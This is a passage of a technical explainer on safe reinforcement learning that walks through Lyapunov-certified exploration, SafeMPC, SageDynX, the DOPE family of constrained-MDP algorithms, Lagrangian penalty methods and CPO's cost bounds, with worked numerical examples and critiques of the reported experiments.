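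Very close to the target, no state can pass this test, because v cannot fall below zero. The algorithm therefore assumes that v decreases in a small starting region, where the designers must supply an initial controller that works. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider this realistic because most physical models are accurate near the target and get worse further away.

### One round of the algorithm

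The practical version of the algorithm repeats six steps:

1. It updates the controller, a neural network, to reduce the predicted cost. A penalty in the objective discourages changes that make the worst-case value of v too high.
2. It holds the new controller fixed and finds the largest c for which every grid point in the level set passes the test.
3. It identifies the experiments it can safely perform. An experiment is a state in the level set together with an action, and it qualifies if the next state is sure to lie in the level set too, even in the worst case.
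4. It selects the experiment with the widest interval for the next value of v.
5. It drives the system to the chosen state, tries the action, and lets the current controller bring the system back.
6. It adds the measurement to the model.

The third step is more permissive than the second. If c is 2.0 and the pendulum is at a state where v is 1.2, an experimental action may raise v to 1.9, because the current controller can recover from anywhere in the level set. An action that might raise v to 2.1 is not allowed. The current controller is therefore the backup policy for the experiments, so they are returnable in the same sense as the rover's moves.

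If an update to the controller shrinks the certified region, the algorithm can return to the previous controller, whose certificate still holds. The algorithm can also use measurements made under earlier controllers to certify a new one before running it, because the model describes how the pendulum responds to a given torque in a given state. That response does not depend on which controller chose the torque.

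Berkenkamp later extended the method to limits on the state, such as a wall that the pendulum must not touch. The algorithm keeps c below the smallest value of v in the forbidden area, so the level set never reaches that area.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies to an idealized version that chooses the controller and c together to make the certified region as large as possible. With probability at least 1−δ, all of the theorem's guarantees hold in every round.

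It guarantees that the certified region lies inside the current controller's true region of attraction, and that no experiment takes the system out of that true region. It also guarantees that, after a finite number of measurements, the algorithm can safely try at least everything that an idealized competitor could. The competitor starts with the same safe experiments, learns each result to within ε, and always picks the best controller. The algorithm also never approves an experiment that this competitor would reject if it learned every result exactly.

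The competitor must expand its safe set step by step from the same start, using the same Lyapunov function, so an algorithm that matches it may still miss some safe states. As with SafeMDP, the number of measurements required grows with the size of the region and with 1/ε².

The proof assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known limit on how irregular the model's errors are relative to the kernel. It also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. A pendulum in gusty wind would not meet this last condition.

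### Fifty measurements

In the experiment, the rough physical model assumed too low a mass and ignored friction. A controller designed for this model pushed the simulated pendulum too weakly and stabilized it only within a small region. Beyond a certain angle, the motor was too weak for any controller to stop the pendulum from falling. The new controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

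After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction, which the experimenters could determine because the pendulum was simulated. The pendulum also returned to the upright position much better than under the initial controller, and it never fell during learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues plot the region's growth but do not quantify it, and they did not run a competing method. The experiment therefore shows that the region can grow safely, but it gives little evidence of how efficiently the algorithm uses its data.

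They also fixed β at 2, as in the Mars experiments, so the theorem's safety guarantee does not cover the run.

### Unreachable states and oversized grids

The practical algorithm loses the exploration guarantee. Finding the controller with the largest certified region is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves the controller by gradient descent and certifies whatever region results. That region may be much smaller than the idealized competitor's.

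Another weakness is that the fifth step assumes the agent can drive the system to any state in the certified region. Suppose the model is most uncertain about a pendulum leaning 0.3 radians to the left and swinging to the right at 2 radians per second. This state may lie inside the level set, yet there may be no safe way to reach it from the upright position. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that unreachable states limit any safe exploration scheme, and Berkenkamp calls theirs "idealized" in his dissertation.

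A person or a simulator could place the pendulum in the desired state, but this is often impossible outside a laboratory. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier methods of learning safe policies for needing such resets. They also point out that an agent cannot steer precisely to an informative state before it knows how the system responds to its actions.

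The grid becomes impractically large once the system has more than a few dimensions. Suppose each coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and τ is 0.02, with distance measured as the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates. The pendulum's two dimensions then require 10,000 grid points, four dimensions require 1.6 billion, and six require over 700 trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest making the grid finer in some places than in others. They also note that slow certification need not endanger the system, which can keep running under an earlier certified controller.

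Newer tools can check whole regions of states instead of grid points. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a program that proves bounds on neural network outputs and can certify that a Lyapunov function decreases throughout a box of states. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a method that divides a neural network's inputs into regions where the network is linear, then verifies the Lyapunov conditions in each region.

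*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then certifies a region beyond the one used for training without retraining. Higher-dimensional systems remain an obstacle, and the paper leaves them to future work. Such tools also check a model that the user supplies, so an agent still learning how its system behaves would need to build its confidence intervals into that model.

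### Planning the way back first

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) addresses how to reach informative states. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, takes an action only if it has already planned a safe route back. SafeMPC builds on model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again from the new state.

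The designers must supply a safe region and a backup controller that keeps the system within its limits once it is there. Berkenkamp notes that a region certified by the 2017 algorithm can serve as the safe region, with the certified controller as backup. The agent can then leave the region for several steps at a time, whereas every experiment in the 2017 algorithm must end inside the certified region after one step.

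At each step, SafeMPC looks for a sequence of T actions that keeps the system within its limits and ends in the safe region, even in the worst case. If it finds one, the agent takes the first action. If it finds none at the next step, the agent follows the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller. The agent starts in the safe region and then has either a new plan or the rest of an old one, so it always has a route back to the safe region. Koller and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits at all times with probability at least 1−δ.

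The old plan is necessary because a new one may not exist. A measurement can shift the model's predictions to include states that the old plan did not have to consider. Even if a new plan exists, the solver may fail to find it because the optimization problem is difficult.

To allow for the worst case, SafeMPC predicts an ellipsoid (an ellipse in any number of dimensions) of possible states for each step of the plan. Each ellipsoid must contain every state that could follow from any state in the previous one, so it has to account for the spread of the previous ellipsoid, the uncertainty of the Gaussian process, and the error from approximating the system with a linear model.

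These errors compound. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by 1.5 and adds up to 0.05. The prediction can be off by up to 0.05 after one step, 0.41 after four and 0.66 after five. If the safe region extends 0.5 to either side of its centre, the agent can certify a four-step route back but not a five-step one. If more data reduces the added error to 0.02 per step, a five-step plan is off by at most 0.26, which is well within the limit. To slow this growth, the agent plans each action as a rule that corrects deviations from the predicted path, instead of as a fixed torque.

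### Horizons of one to five steps

Koller and colleagues tested how the planning horizon T affects exploration, using a simulated pendulum half a metre long with a mass of 0.15 kilograms. The physical model again assumed too low a mass and no friction. The agent began with 25 measurements from the safe region and then sought the states and actions where its model was most uncertain. They judged success by how much information the measurements gave about the model's errors.

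In the first test, the experimenters could reset the pendulum to any state from which the agent had a plan to return. With a horizon of one step, the agent had to return to the safe region immediately, so it measured only a narrow zone around that region and soon learned little more. A horizon of four steps gave the best results. With five, the predicted sets were initially so large that the agent could certify few routes, so it explored too cautiously. Berkenkamp adds that the longest horizon would do best if the experiment ran long enough.

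The second test had no resets, so the agent had to travel to each place it wanted to measure. A horizon of four steps again did best over 200 iterations, with five slightly behind, but after 50 iterations three and four steps had yielded similar amounts of information. Since the best horizon depends on how much the agent already knows, Koller and colleagues suggest starting with short plans and lengthening them as the model improves.

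The experimenters avoided one difficulty by deriving the safe region from the backup controller's true region of attraction, which an agent that doesn't know its system could not calculate. They also fixed β at 2, so the proof does not cover the experiments.

### Safety plans and task plans

The route back to the safe region can be much shorter than the plan for the task. A racing driver needs only a moment to brake, but has to look much further ahead to judge how steering now will affect the car's speed after the next bend. SafeMPC can therefore plan the route back and the task separately, provided that both plans start with the same action. In the pendulum test without resets, adding a second plan of five steps yielded more information at every horizon except one.

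A simpler design would let the task planner choose an action and then substitute the closest safe one. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail. In its example, an agent stands at 0 on a number line where negative numbers are unsafe. It would gain 2 at −1 and 1 at +1, so the task planner always proposes moving left. The closest safe action is to stand still, so the agent stays at 0 forever, although it could safely gain 1 by moving right.

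They also tested SafeMPC on a cart that balances a pole while moving along a rail from position −2 to 2.6. The rail ends at 3.0, so the cart has little room to overshoot, and the pole must not hit the floor. The agent started with no measurements and learned over eight episodes of 50 steps each, and they repeated this six times. SafeMPC's return plan was two steps long. For comparison, they ran an agent that planned cautiously but had no return plan and no old plan to fall back on.

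| Length of task plan | Failures without return plan | Failures with return plan | Cost without return plan | Cost with return plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 steps | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 steps | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

The cost measures how far the cart was from its goal during the last episode, averaged over successful runs. With a task plan of 15 steps, safety raised the cost by only about 7%. With five steps, the agent with a return plan never failed but hardly did its task. The agent without a return plan failed at five steps because it ignored the later consequences of its actions. At 15 steps, it often seemed unable to find a plan at all and had nothing to fall back on.

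Each setting had 48 runs in total, so even zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. As in the pendulum tests, Koller and colleagues designed the backup controller using the true dynamics.

### Learning without going back

SafeMPC guarantees that the agent stays safe but not that it learns enough to do its task well. Prajapat and colleagues' SageDynX algorithm guarantees both and needs no resets.

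Like SafeMPC, SageDynX requires a safe region and a plan that ends there. The plan must be safe under every version of the dynamics consistent with the data. Under at least one of these versions, the plan must also take the agent to a state where the model is very uncertain.

The agent may not reach that state, since it doesn't know the true dynamics, but it doesn't need to reach it exactly because it learns something either way. Suppose there is no noise and errors add up without growing. If the model predicted the effect of each action to within 0.01, the agent would be at most 0.1 from its predicted state after ten steps. If it ends up 0.3 away, the model's error must have exceeded 0.01 somewhere along the route, and the measurements taken there are informative. If it arrives close to the intended state, it can take a useful measurement there.

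To avoid learning more than the task requires, SageDynX compares the highest reward that any plausible dynamics would allow with the reward that the best certified plan is sure to earn. Exploration can stop when the difference is within the loss the user accepts. For example, it can stop if the two rewards are 10.0 and 9.7 and the user accepts a loss of 0.5. Wachi and Sui's rover stops early for a similar reason, but it knows how it moves and has to learn only the terrain and the rewards.

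If the gap is too large, the agent follows a safe plan until it has taken an informative measurement, then updates its model and plans again from its current position. It always has a route back to the safe region, but returns only if it can find no plan from its current position that includes an informative measurement, or once exploration is complete.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent is safe at all times and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. Near-optimal here means close to the best safe policy that the agent can reach by gradually extending the set of policies it already knows to be safe. They also prove that any algorithm of this kind needs a number of measurements that grows at least as fast as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error. With a common choice of kernel, SageDynX comes close to this limit.

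The guarantee still requires the agent to already know the dynamics accurately inside the safe region. The agent must also be able to travel between any two states there within a fixed time under every plausible version of the dynamics. The 2017 algorithm relied on a similar assumption about its whole certified region, including the parts added during learning. SageDynX needs the assumption only for the region designated as safe, and the agent can take informative measurements outside it.

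### A drone and a race car

In simulation, Prajapat and colleagues had a drone follow a heart-shaped path under aerodynamic disturbances and a car follow a reference path around a track. The drone's state had six dimensions and the car's had four, too many for a fixed grid to be practical. SageDynX instead samples a limited number of plausible dynamics models and plans for all of them from the current state. On a computer with an ordinary graphics card, it calculated each control sequence for the car in 32 milliseconds on average, fast enough for real-time use.

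They compared SageDynX with two other agents. One never updated its model, and the other explored first and started the task after 500 steps for the drone and 1,000 for the car. Regret here was the distance between an agent's position and that of an agent that knew the dynamics perfectly, summed over time. Over ten random seeds, SageDynX had about a tenth as much regret as either alternative in both tasks. Part of its lead over the second agent comes from the setup, since that agent ignored the reference path while exploring.

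Prajapat and colleagues name two limitations. The algorithm plans for the largest possible disturbance at every step, which can make it more cautious than necessary. Also, safety is guaranteed indefinitely, but near-optimal reward is guaranteed only for a fixed number of steps ahead. If small differences between states grow from one step to the next, as they did in the example with a factor of 1.5, the bound on exploration time increases exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

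## Learning a finite problem without exceeding a cost budget

The drone and the race car must avoid forbidden states at every step, but some kinds of harm are acceptable in small amounts. A radio transmitter may use high power now and then if its average radiation stays low, and a self-driving car may brake hard occasionally if the ride is comfortable overall. In such cases, designers can set a budget for the expected cost of a whole episode.

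*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) presents Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration (DOPE), an algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Each step has a reward and a cost, both between 0 and 1. A policy π has an expected total reward V_r(π) and an expected total cost V_c(π) per episode, and it is safe if V_c(π) is at most the budget C. The best policy, π*, is the safe policy with the highest V_r.

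That policy may have to act at random. Suppose an episode has a single step, in which the agent can either earn 1 at a cost of 1 or do nothing. With a budget of 0.5, the best safe policy is to toss a coin. An agent that always made the same choice would have to do nothing to stay within the budget.

If the agent runs policy π_k in episode k, its regret after K episodes is

R(K) = Σ ( V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ), with V_c(π_k) ≤ C for every k

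The condition on the right means that the agent cannot reduce its regret by overspending in early episodes to learn faster.

### Policies of unknown cost

In one of Bura and colleagues' test problems, a device streams video from a wireless base station. At each of ten steps it requests either a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. The device stores up to 20 packets, and the goal is to never run out. Each use of the fast service costs 1, and the budget is 5.

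Suppose a policy uses the fast service whenever the device has fewer than three packets. The policy's expected cost depends on how quickly the video uses up packets, which is unknown. The device could learn this rate by running the policy, but it may do so only if the policy is already known to be safe.

DOPE avoids this circularity by using a safe baseline policy. The agent knows that this policy's expected cost, C_b, is below the budget. The baseline can perform badly. For example, the streaming device could always use the slow service, which incurs no cost but lets the video stall. The baseline also may not visit every state that matters, so the agent cannot learn everything it needs by running the baseline alone.

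### Pessimism about cost

DOPE counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. The observed frequency P̂ is its estimate of the transition probability, and after n trials of the action the margin of error is

√( 4 P̂ (1−P̂) L / n ) + 14L / (3n)

L is a logarithm that grows slowly with the size of the problem and the number of episodes. For the streaming device, with a million episodes and δ = 5%, it is about 23.5. If an action has led to a particular state in 30% of 100 trials, the margin is more than 100 percentage points, so the estimate is useless. After 10,000 trials with the same frequency, the margin is about 5.5 points. The models within these margins form a confidence set and, with high probability, this set contains the true model in every episode.

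DOPE then adds two penalties to the estimated cost of each action. The first is the margin of error in that cost. The second is the episode length H times the sum of the margins of error in the next-state probabilities, because an unexpected transition could add a cost of up to 1 at each remaining step. In a ten-step episode, margins that sum to 0.1 add a penalty of 1, the highest possible cost of a single step.

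Suppose the budget is 10, the baseline policy costs 6, and the agent estimates the cost of a promising candidate policy at 9, give or take 3. The candidate could cost 12, so if the estimate stays at 9, the agent cannot adopt it until the margin of error falls to 1. This takes about nine times as much data, since the margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. The baseline may supply little of that data, because it may rarely visit the states where the candidate's cost is uncertain.

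Pessimism about cost stifles exploration because the actions the agent has tried least carry the largest penalties. The planner avoids these actions, so their penalties stay large.

### Optimism about reward and the model

To counteract this, DOPE also adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is H/(C−C_b) times the corresponding cost penalty. If episodes have H = 20 steps, the budget C is 10 and the baseline's cost C_b is 6, each unit of penalty comes with 5 units of bonus. The penalty still limits how often the agent may take an uncertain action, but within that limit the agent prefers policies it can learn from.

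The regret proof determines the size of the bonus. At first, the best safe policy may appear to exceed the cost budget, so the agent may be able to follow it only part of the time and must follow the baseline otherwise. The bonus makes up for the lost reward, so the estimated reward of the agent's plan is always at least as high as the true reward of the best safe policy.

DOPE also chooses its model optimistically, planning with whichever model in the confidence set allows the highest reward within the budget. The true model may be less favourable, but the penalty for uncertain transitions covers the largest increase in expected cost that this could cause. Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−5δ, every policy DOPE runs is safe.

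### One linear program for policy and model

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent can plan backwards from the last step, choosing the best action in each state. This method does not work directly with a budget, because how much of the budget the agent can use in one state depends on how much it uses elsewhere. DOPE instead solves a linear program whose unknowns are visit frequencies, as Moldovan and Abbeel's method does for their rover.

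If the agent knew the transition probabilities P, the unknowns would be w_h(s,a), the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. These numbers form an occupancy measure, a version of the state-visitation distribution that includes actions and does not discount later steps. The program is

maximise Σ w_h(s,a) r_h(s,a)

subject to Σ w_h(s,a) c_h(s,a) ≤ C

and Σ_a w_h(s,a) = Σ w_{h−1}(s',a') P(s | s',a')

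where r and c are the reward and cost of each action. The last line requires that the agent arrives in each state as often as it acts there. It applies from the second step onwards, since the starting state is fixed. The policy follows from the solution: in state s at step h, the agent takes action a with probability w_h(s,a) / Σ_b w_h(s,b).

DOPE has to choose a model as well. Its unknowns are z_h(s,a,s'), the probability of being in s at step h, taking action a and moving to s'. With m as the margin for that transition, the program requires

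(P̂ − m) Σ_y z_h(s,a,y) ≤ z_h(s,a,s') ≤ (P̂ + m) Σ_y z_h(s,a,y)

This keeps the chosen model inside the confidence set, and every condition stays linear. However, the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of states. The streaming device has 21 states, which gives 21 × 2 × 21 × 10 = 8,820 unknowns. A Martian grid of 1,600 squares, with four possible moves and episodes of 100 steps, would have about a billion.

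### The baseline phase and the regret bound

At first the penalties are so large that no policy fits the budget, not even the baseline. DOPE therefore runs the baseline for an initial phase of about

S²AH⁴ / (C−C_b)²

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. By then it has enough data for the baseline to pass the pessimistic test. The program then always has a solution, and at least one policy that fits the budget visits every state that the best safe policy visits.

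Bura and colleagues prove that DOPE's regret is at most about

S H³ √(AK) / (C−C_b)

for large K, again without constants and logarithms. The factor √K means that the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, and that the agent needs four times as many episodes to halve it. The factor S√A reflects how many transition probabilities there are to learn. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that violates the budget while it learns, has a bound of S H² √(AK) for both its regret and its total violation. DOPE reduces the violation to zero, but multiplies the regret bound by H/(C−C_b). For the streaming device with a baseline cost of 1, that factor is 10/4 = 2.5.

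For the same device, the formula gives a baseline phase of about 551,000 episodes. DOPE's regret bound is also uninformative until that phase ends. Even an agent that earned no reward would have a regret of at most HK, and the bound falls below HK only when K exceeds the length of the phase.

Both formulas get worse as the baseline's cost approaches the budget, because the difference is all the agent can spend on uncertain actions. In the example with a budget of 10 and a candidate that could cost 12, suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin before each episode to decide whether to run the baseline or the candidate. If the baseline costs 6, the agent can run the candidate two-thirds of the time, since 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 12 = 10. A more expensive baseline leaves less room:

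| Baseline cost | Share of episodes for the candidate | DOPE's regret bound | DOPE's baseline phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 67% | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 9 | 33% | 4 times | 16 times |
| 9.8 | 9% | 20 times | 400 times |

The last two columns are relative to the first row.

### Three small test problems

Besides the streaming device, Bura and colleagues used a circle of three states and a shop that orders stock for a week. In the circle, the agent either moves on at no cost or stays put at a cost of 1, and its budget for six steps is 3. The shop can store six items and pays for ordering and storage. They ran each algorithm 20 times. The baselines were the best policies for a much smaller budget, which the paper gives as a tenth of the actual budget in some places and a fifth in others.

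OptCMDP had low regret but clearly exceeded the budget in all three problems, while DOPE never exceeded it. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline, then slowed to the predicted square-root growth. OptCMDP learned faster on the streaming and stock problems because nothing restricted its exploration.

The most informative comparison is with OptPess-LP, which *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced to meet the same safety requirement. OptPess-LP adds a penalty to costs and a bonus to rewards, but plans with the estimated model instead of an optimistic one. It runs the baseline until the pessimistic estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the budget. If the true cost is 6 and the budget is 10, the estimate must fall below 8.

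OptPess-LP's regret bound is only √S times DOPE's, a factor of about 4.6 for the streaming device. In the tests, however, OptPess-LP kept using the baseline policy for so long that its regret on the streaming problem was still growing linearly after DOPE's had levelled off. Bura and colleagues attribute the difference to DOPE's optimism about the model, but DOPE's margins are also tighter, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

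They also varied the baseline and found that less conservative ones led to somewhat lower regret. This seems to contradict the table above, where a higher-cost baseline makes the bound worse. The likely explanation is that their higher-cost baselines also earned more reward, since each was the best policy for its budget, whereas the formula also allows for baselines with high cost and low reward.

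### Tighter bounds since DOPE

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced DOPE+, an algorithm that reduces the factor H³ in the regret bound to H^2.5. DOPE sets its penalty as if an unexpected transition could add up to H to the cost at every step. But an episode's total cost is at most H, so the outcome cannot be that uncertain at every step. DOPE+ bounds the uncertainty of the episode as a whole, which allows smaller penalties and bonuses.

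They also found a minor flaw in DOPE's proof. The proof requires that penalties never grow as data accumulates, but the original formula allows this. A slightly larger penalty fixes the problem. In a test of 200,000 episodes on a modified version of the three-state circle, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither exceeded the budget.

No algorithm can have regret below about H^1.5 √(SAK), even without a budget. If the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget is a fixed fraction of H, the bound for DOPE+ exceeds this limit by only a factor of √S. If the gap is small, the bound is far above this limit.

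*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows that much of the loss from a weak baseline is avoidable. It distinguishes d, the gap between the budget and the known baseline's cost, from ρ, the gap between the budget and the lowest cost of any policy. With a budget of 10, a baseline that costs 9.8 has d = 0.2. If the lowest-cost policy costs 2, then ρ = 8, but the agent does not know which policy that is.

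Their algorithm, MA-OPS, first looks for a lower-cost baseline. It builds on S-OPS, by Stradi and colleagues, which uses the weighted coin from the earlier example. A candidate's cost cannot exceed H, even when the agent knows nothing else about it, so the agent can give the candidate some share of the episodes from the start. MA-OPS uses these episodes to search for low-cost policies until it has one whose gap is certain to be at least half of ρ. In the example, this new baseline has a cost of at most 6. MA-OPS then uses it to learn the task.

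| Algorithm | Main term of the regret bound |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³ √(S³AK) / d |
| DOPE | H³ S √(AK) / d |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 S √(AK) / d |
| MA-OPS | H³ S √(AK) / ρ |

In the example, replacing d with ρ makes the main term 40 times smaller. The weak baseline still adds a term proportional to 1/(dρ), but that term does not grow with the number of episodes. DOPE+ still has the better dependence on H, but MA-OPS also works when rewards change arbitrarily between episodes.

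Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can avoid this extra term. In their proof, each episode has one decision with three actions. One is the baseline and the other two earn more, but only one of those two has a low cost, and the agent does not know which. Until it finds out, it can choose them in only about a fraction d/ρ of episodes, and each try gives information proportional to ρ². It therefore gains information at a rate proportional to dρ and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to tell the two apart.

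An agent with no baseline has to accept some violations. Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose total violation stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, but this total lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. Stradi and colleagues achieve a fixed limit without allowing this offsetting.

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use when there are very many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) replaces the table of states with a linear function of their features and still keeps every episode's policy within the budget. Wendl and colleagues bound the regret for continuous states.

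### Disasters within the budget

A budget on expected cost does not limit the cost of any single episode. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, each step in a damaged state costs 1, and the budget is 10. A policy that incurs no cost in 99% of episodes and spends the other 1% entirely in a damaged state has an expected cost of 10. DOPE could run this policy in every one of 1,000 episodes without breaking the constraint, and about ten of those episodes would be spent entirely in a damaged state.

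Bura and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that the system could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. That might be completely unacceptable in a power grid, where it could trip the breakers. The weighted coin has a similar weakness. The expected cost stays within the budget of 10 when averaged over the toss, but it may be 12 in the episodes where the candidate runs.

One alternative is to limit the cost of every step. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as safe only if its average cost is below a threshold and every state it could lead to also has a safe action. A low-cost step then cannot make up for a high-cost one. In the example, if every action in the damaged state costs 1 and the threshold is lower, that state has no safe action, so any action with even a small chance of leading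 there is also unsafe.

Their algorithm needs no safe baseline, but it violates the constraint while it learns, and the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. The threshold still applies to the average cost, so with a limit of 0.5 the agent may take an action whose cost is 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

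## Simulated robots trained under an average cost limit

DOPE keeps a count for every combination of state, action and next state, which is impossible for a robot with many joints. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid whose state is described by 102 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, a table of the humanoid's states would need more than 10^30 rows. They instead used a neural network policy that turns the 102 numbers into ten motor commands.

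Such a network can learn under the same kind of budget as DOPE. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, call this kind of budget the most widely adopted constraint in safe reinforcement learning. Most methods accept violations during training and aim for a final policy that meets the limit.

With this approach, the policy can be a large network that starts with random weights, and the agent needs no Lipschitz constant, baseline policy or certified start. Violations in a simulator are harmless, so if only the final policy will control a real robot, restricting the agent during training would slow it down without making anyone safer. Training in a simulator is also fast. Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm for 500 million steps in 13 minutes on one graphics card.

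The argument fails where the simulator is not good enough. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect simulators to fall short on tasks that involve people, and predict that developers will then train agents directly in the real world.

### A penalty that follows the cost

A simple way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, but the right penalty is hard to guess. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tests, a four-legged robot called an ant earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1, it incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

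Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty during training. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost and C the limit, the agent maximises

J(π) − λ ( J_c(π) − C )

where λ is the penalty weight. After each round of training, the weight changes to

max( 0, λ + η ( J_c(π) − C ) )

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit, and falls while the cost is below it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that with the ideal weight, any standard algorithm could solve the constrained problem. However, nothing tells the designer in advance how a given weight will make the agent behave.

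Suppose the limit is 25, η is 0.01 and the current policy has a cost of 125 per episode. Each update then raises the weight by 1. If the ideal weight is 2 but the policy responds slowly, the weight may reach 3 before the cost comes down. The robot is now too cautious, and its cost drops to 5. The weight falls by only 0.2 per update, so it takes five updates to return to 2, and meanwhile the robot earns less reward than it could within the limit. If the weight then falls too far, the cost rises above the limit again.

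Control engineers call this integral control because the weight responds to the sum of past errors. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds two terms to dampen the swings. One is proportional to the current excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit. The other grows when the cost is rising, even if it is still below the limit.

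All these versions react to costs that the robot has already incurred. In Ray and colleagues' experiments, most updates used 30 episodes of data. At a cost of 125 per episode, the robot would spend 3,750 steps doing something unsafe before the first correction.

A robot that has kept to its limit so far can still exceed it, because a new skill can suddenly make a higher weight necessary. Achiam and colleagues' ant stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply. They also tried starting simpler robots with a weight of 1,000, which kept them within the limit but could greatly reduce their reward. A high starting weight also falls during training, so it may be low by the time the robot learns something dangerous.

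### New policies visit new states

Achiam and colleagues wanted to limit the cost of a new policy before the robot runs it. The robot's data comes from its old policy π, but the new policy π′ visits different states. An exact identity relates the two:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A^π(s,a) ] / (1−γ)

Here the state s is drawn from the new policy's state-visitation distribution d^π′, and the action a is drawn from π′. The advantage A^π(s,a) is the extra reward the agent can expect from taking action a once in state s and then following π, compared with following π from the start. The same identity holds for costs, with a cost advantage in place of A^π.

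The robot does not know d^π′ until it has run the new policy, so constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues propose, uses d^π instead. It estimates how much the new actions would add in the states that the old policy visits.

CPO's estimate of the extra cost can miss a danger entirely. Suppose a robot's old policy always stays at S, where there is no cost. A place B, next to S, has a vase. If someone put the robot at B, the old policy would drive back to S without touching anything. The new policy moves from S to B with probability 0.1, always knocks the vase at a cost of 1, and then returns. Moving from S to B has a cost advantage of zero, because it is calculated as if the old policy took over at B. Knocking the vase at B has a cost advantage of 1, but this gets no weight in the estimate because the old policy never goes to B. The estimated extra cost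 is therefore zero. With γ = 0.9, about 8% of the new policy's discounted visits are to B, and its discounted cost is 0.83.

Neither change does harm without the other, so the estimate works well for small changes. If the new policy goes to B only 1% of the time and knocks the vase on only 1% of its visits, the true cost is about 0.0009, and the estimate, which is still zero, has a negligible error.

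### A bound of 1,400 on a cost of at most 100

CPO therefore keeps each new policy close to the old one. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Averaged over the states that the old policy visits, the divergence may not exceed a step size δ. If δ = 0.01, the probability of any given action changes by at most about 7 percentage points on average. Among the policies within this limit, called the "trust region", CPO looks for the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is also within its limit.

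Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is then at most

C + √(2δ) γ ε / (1−γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy's actions have in any state. It has to cover every state because the trust region limits only an average. In a state that the old policy rarely visits, the new one may act very differently.

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound permits an excess of 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The permitted excess is 14 times this maximum, so any policy would satisfy the bound.

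The square in the formula makes the permitted excess this large. When γ = 0.99, a run lasts about 100 steps. One factor of 100 comes from adding up the costs of those steps, and the other arises because a single different action can change where the robot is for the rest of the run. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ of about five billionths, two million times smaller than before.

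Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would keep every policy within the limit if the first one is, but its steps might be very small when γ is close to 1. They chose larger steps with a weaker guarantee. *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) presents CPO as a response to the lack of any bound on violations in Lagrangian training. CPO does bound violations, but with ordinary settings only experiments can show whether the robot stays near its limit.

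### How CPO takes a step

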